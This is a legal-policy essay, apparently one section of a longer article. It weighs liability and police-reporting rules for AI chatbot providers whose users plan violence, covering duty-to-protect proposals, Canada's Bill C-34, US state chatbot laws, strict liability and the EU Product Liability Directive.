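Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, proposes a rule between no duty and ordinary negligence. A provider would have a duty to protect others only after its software had flagged a user and a person had reviewed the case. It would then have to take reasonable steps, such as restricting the account or alerting the police or an emergency contact. The duty could at first cover only the most serious and credible threats.

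By Lior's count, 29 American states already have a similar rule requiring therapists to warn or protect potential victims, and another 17 allow them to do so. Lior thinks the duty would be easier to justify for AI companies, because they owe their users much less confidentiality than therapists owe their patients.

The proposal would remove claims about conversations nobody read, where jurors have the least evidence of how the danger looked at the time. In the example, it cuts the disputed attacks from 20 to 10. It would not make judgment of the remaining ten fairer, because jurors would still have to decide whether a reviewer should have seen the danger in messages whose author later killed somebody. Lior's own article shows how easily hindsight affects such judgments. Lior writes of Tumbler Ridge that "the warning signs were clear", while noting that neither OpenAI nor the authorities had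 released what the shooter wrote to ChatGPT.

Lior worries about false positives because even trained therapists struggle to predict violence. Users who write about violence often don't name a target, so a reviewer may not know whom to warn.

Lior also worries that companies would stop monitoring, since a company that reviews nobody would never have the duty. Lior expects courts not to excuse wilful blindness when everyone knows that serious harm can occur. That seems optimistic, because the platform cases suggest that wilful blindness usually requires a belief about a particular wrongdoer. Lior treats the 38 flags on the son's account in *Gavalas v. Google* as ample warning, but if nobody at Google read them, the duty as Lior defines it never began.

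A legislature could close part of the gap by treating a flag as reviewed once it had waited for a fixed time, say seven days. A provider would then gain nothing by leaving its queue unread. It could still avoid flags by making its software less sensitive, so someone outside the company would also have to test the software.

### Compulsory reporting and a triage agency

Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that a for-profit company should not decide alone whether to tell the police about a threat. As Diab notes, Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions, and internet companies to report child sexual abuse material they discover.

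Diab nonetheless opposes a legal duty to report threats because companies would report ambiguous messages to protect themselves, as banks do, and leave the police to sort them out. Many people also use chatbots to work through feelings they would not share with anyone else, and they might stop if any message could lead to a police report. Geist adds that the same logic would apply to other companies that handle people's writing, so the duty could spread to e-mails, text messages and stored documents.

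If the hypothetical provider responded to a reporting law by sending the police every flag, it would make 100,040 reports instead of 1,030. The police would learn of 40 attackers instead of 30 and, at the same 20% success rate, would stop eight attacks instead of six. The provider would also report another 99,000 harmless people. At $50,000 a report, the extra reports would cost about $5 billion and prevent $200 million of harm. Even this estimate assumes the police would be as effective with nearly a hundred times as many reports.

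Some commentators want companies to report to an independent agency with trained threat assessors, who would decide what to pass on to the police. Canadian banks report to a similar body. Diab answers that the agency would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations, and would still judge fragments of language without knowing the person's circumstances.

Diab is right about the scanning, but an agency with access to police records would know much more about the person than the company does. Suppose police had taken guns from the homes of half the attackers and of one in 200 harmless users. Checking the 100,040 flags against those records would leave 520 people, of whom 20, or 3.8%, would be attackers. That is slightly better than the 2.9% the provider's reviewers achieved, though this check would find ten fewer attackers. It would also give a government agency the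 names of 100,000 harmless people because of something they typed.

An agency could also apply more consistent standards than competing companies do, but it too would be judged in hindsight. After a massacre, the public would ask why the agency had closed the case, so its staff would have the same reason as a company's staff to report weak suspicions.

### What legislators have proposed

Canada has come closest to a reporting rule for threats in chatbot conversations. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced on 10 June, would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media and chatbot services. The Commission would have to publish guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person.

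That standard does not require the threat to be imminent, and a conversation that led trained reviewers to consider calling the police would very likely meet it. But the guidelines would only set out when a company *should* report, and the bill does not otherwise require it to report threats or to search for harmful content. A company would have to tell the Commission what criteria, "if any", it uses for notifying the police and how often it notified them. A company with no criteria could comply by saying so. These requirements are close to what Geist argued for, which was disclosure of companies' standards and yearly figures.

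The guidelines could matter in court even though they are voluntary. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States because courts may use them to decide what care was reasonable.

Another part of the bill could create more evidence for jurors to judge with hindsight. When a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. If the company logs these interruptions, it will have a dated record of each time its software detected an apparent intention of this kind. If one of those users later kills someone, a jury that sees the interruptions will want to know why nobody called the police.

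Companies that break the law would face penalties of up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, although the bill gives them a due diligence defence. An Epoch Times commentary argues that penalties this large, combined with unclear duties, will push AI companies to do more than the law requires. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association similarly worries about online platforms suppressing lawful speech, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*.

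Rules made in advance are also subject to hindsight, because legislators often write them after a disaster. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, mentioned Tumbler Ridge when he defended it before a parliamentary committee. A legislator thinking of that shooter may choose a threshold that would have caught her without considering how many harmless users it would also catch.

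The committee had one day of public testimony left in early December and will consider amendments in the new year. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill fell short of what the province had wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). Later that month Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

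American legislators have concentrated on what chatbots say to users. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the provisions of state and federal chatbot bills into six groups, including transparency, age checks and content safety, and police reporting is not one of them. A Colorado law taking effect on 1 January 2027 requires companies to offer resources to users who express mental health struggles, according to a legislator's statement carried by Capitol Releases.

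A California bill would go a little further by requiring companion chatbots to respond to a "credible crisis expression". According to GovBuddy's *AB 1988*, this includes an intent to harm others as well as oneself. The companies would document these cases and, from 2028, report on them every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, not to the police. The bill had reached the state Senate by 21 May 2026, according to CalMatters' *Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act* (2026). The reports could show how common such messages are, one of the figures that courts lack.

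### Strict liability for misuse

The law makes people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers pay for the injuries they cause, even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should treat the development of advanced AI the same way. Weil objects that courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether it was reasonable to drive such a large car. Similarly, an AI developer could follow every recognised practice and still release something dangerous, because those practices may not be good enough.

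Strict liability has two advantages in cases of missed misuse. Courts don't have to decide whether a reviewer should have seen the danger, so overestimating its probability in hindsight matters much less. Providers also can't avoid liability by not monitoring, because they pay for an attack whether or not anyone read the attacker's messages.

Strict liability would be worse for innocent users. Suppose a referral costs the provider $1,000 in staff time, and a successful one saves it $100 million in damages. If the police have a 20% chance of stopping a real attacker, the provider gains by referring anyone whose chance of attacking is above 1 in 20,000. Even the users its reviewers had dismissed had a chance of about 1 in 10,000, so the provider would report all 100,000 harmless people its software had flagged. Making the provider also pay for the harm done by mistaken referrals would remove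 most of this incentive to over-report, because that harm, together with police time, raises the sensible threshold to 1 in 400 in this example.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model helps to cause, although the developer receives only part of the benefit. In one of the article's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. Under general strict liability, the developer would pay for the theft but receive nothing extra for the good that thousands of other students did with the same lessons, so it might make the model worse at teaching programming. Likewise, a developer whose model answered questions about safe doses of a common medicine would pay whenever somebody used an answer to harm themselves.

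Supporters answer that governments can subsidise AI for the benefits it spreads. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help, because even a heavily subsidised developer could avoid paying damages by making its model refuse risky questions. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would work, and no government is likely to run one.

A narrower rule could cover only abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan thinks the line would be difficult to draw, since finding flaws in software is useful both to people who repair it and to people who attack it. Courts have also generally refused to impose this kind of liability on sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to the people who use them. And the narrower rule would not cover most missed misuse, which involves ordinary abilities.

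Strict liability also leaves room for hindsight, because the victim still has to show that the AI contributed to the harm, which is a different question from whether the provider should have reported the user. If a killer only confided in a chatbot, the chatbot did not help him, and his victims would still have to argue that the company had a duty to report him. Karadeglija notes that media reports in September suggested ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter. If it did, jurors would have to decide whether she would have carried out the attack without it.

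Hindsight could favour either side on that question. Jurors who read a killer's conversations with the chatbot may see every answer as a step towards the killing, which helps the victims. But people who know an outcome also tend to see it as inevitable, and a juror who thinks the killing was bound to happen may decide that the chatbot made no difference. No experiment seems to have tested this with AI.

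Courts would also have to judge foreseeability even under Weil's rule, which covers only "foreseeable harms" that arise from what makes the activity dangerous. This should matter less than in a negligence case, because the question is whether people might use such a system for this kind of harm, not whether this user would. In the experiment with German judges, knowing the outcome had no significant effect on whether they thought *some* harm was foreseeable.

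Weil's proposal for punitive damages is more exposed to hindsight bias. Weil wants courts to impose them when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the catastrophe. A jury would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, having just heard about the limited harm. In Kneer and Skoczen's experiments, knowing the outcome had its largest effect on punishment.

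A public fund could compensate victims without anyone judging the provider's conduct, much as British banks now repay many fraud victims without proof of fault. Ramakrishnan points out that such a scheme need not depend on lawsuits, and sees no obvious reason to limit it to people harmed by AI. A fund would give providers no reason to monitor for misuse, so it would need to accompany another rule.

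### The new European and state laws

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even without proof of carelessness. This liability covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data.

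The directive sets no monitoring standard for a provider to meet before anyone is hurt. After a harm, the court has to decide whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, given how they could reasonably be expected to use it. Hindsight can easily affect that judgment, though the directive contains some protection. A better version released later does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. A manufacturer also has a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove it. That knowledge includes whatever emerged while the manufacturer still controlled the product, so a provider that runs a chatbot and updates it every week has to keep up with new research well after the launch.

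Victims may gain more from the directive's rules on evidence. A court can order the company to disclose records once the victim has made a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

Missing a dangerous user may not count as a defect. A chatbot that explains how to build a bomb is easier to call defective than one whose provider read a threat and did not call the police, because the provider's failure looks more like careless conduct than a bad product. Each country's own fault law still governs claims about such conduct. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for these claims but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. A harmless user who spent weeks in custody after a mistaken referral could rarely use the new product liability directive either, because its list of harms does not include loss of liberty.

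According to Ramakrishnan, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to disclose their precautions against the misuse of highly dangerous abilities, such as conducting a cyberattack that could kill thousands of people. California's law, in force since January 2026, concerns catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours.

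The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people and wounded 27, would have been too small to count as a catastrophe under California's law. Neither law tells a provider when to refer a violent user to the police, and the state enforces both, so victims still have to bring an ordinary lawsuit. But the laws require developers to write down their precautions before any harm occurs. If a company publicly promised that staff would read certain flags within a day and then left one unread for a month, a jury could find the breach without estimating how dangerous the user had seemed, though a company can avoid this by publishing a vaguer promise.
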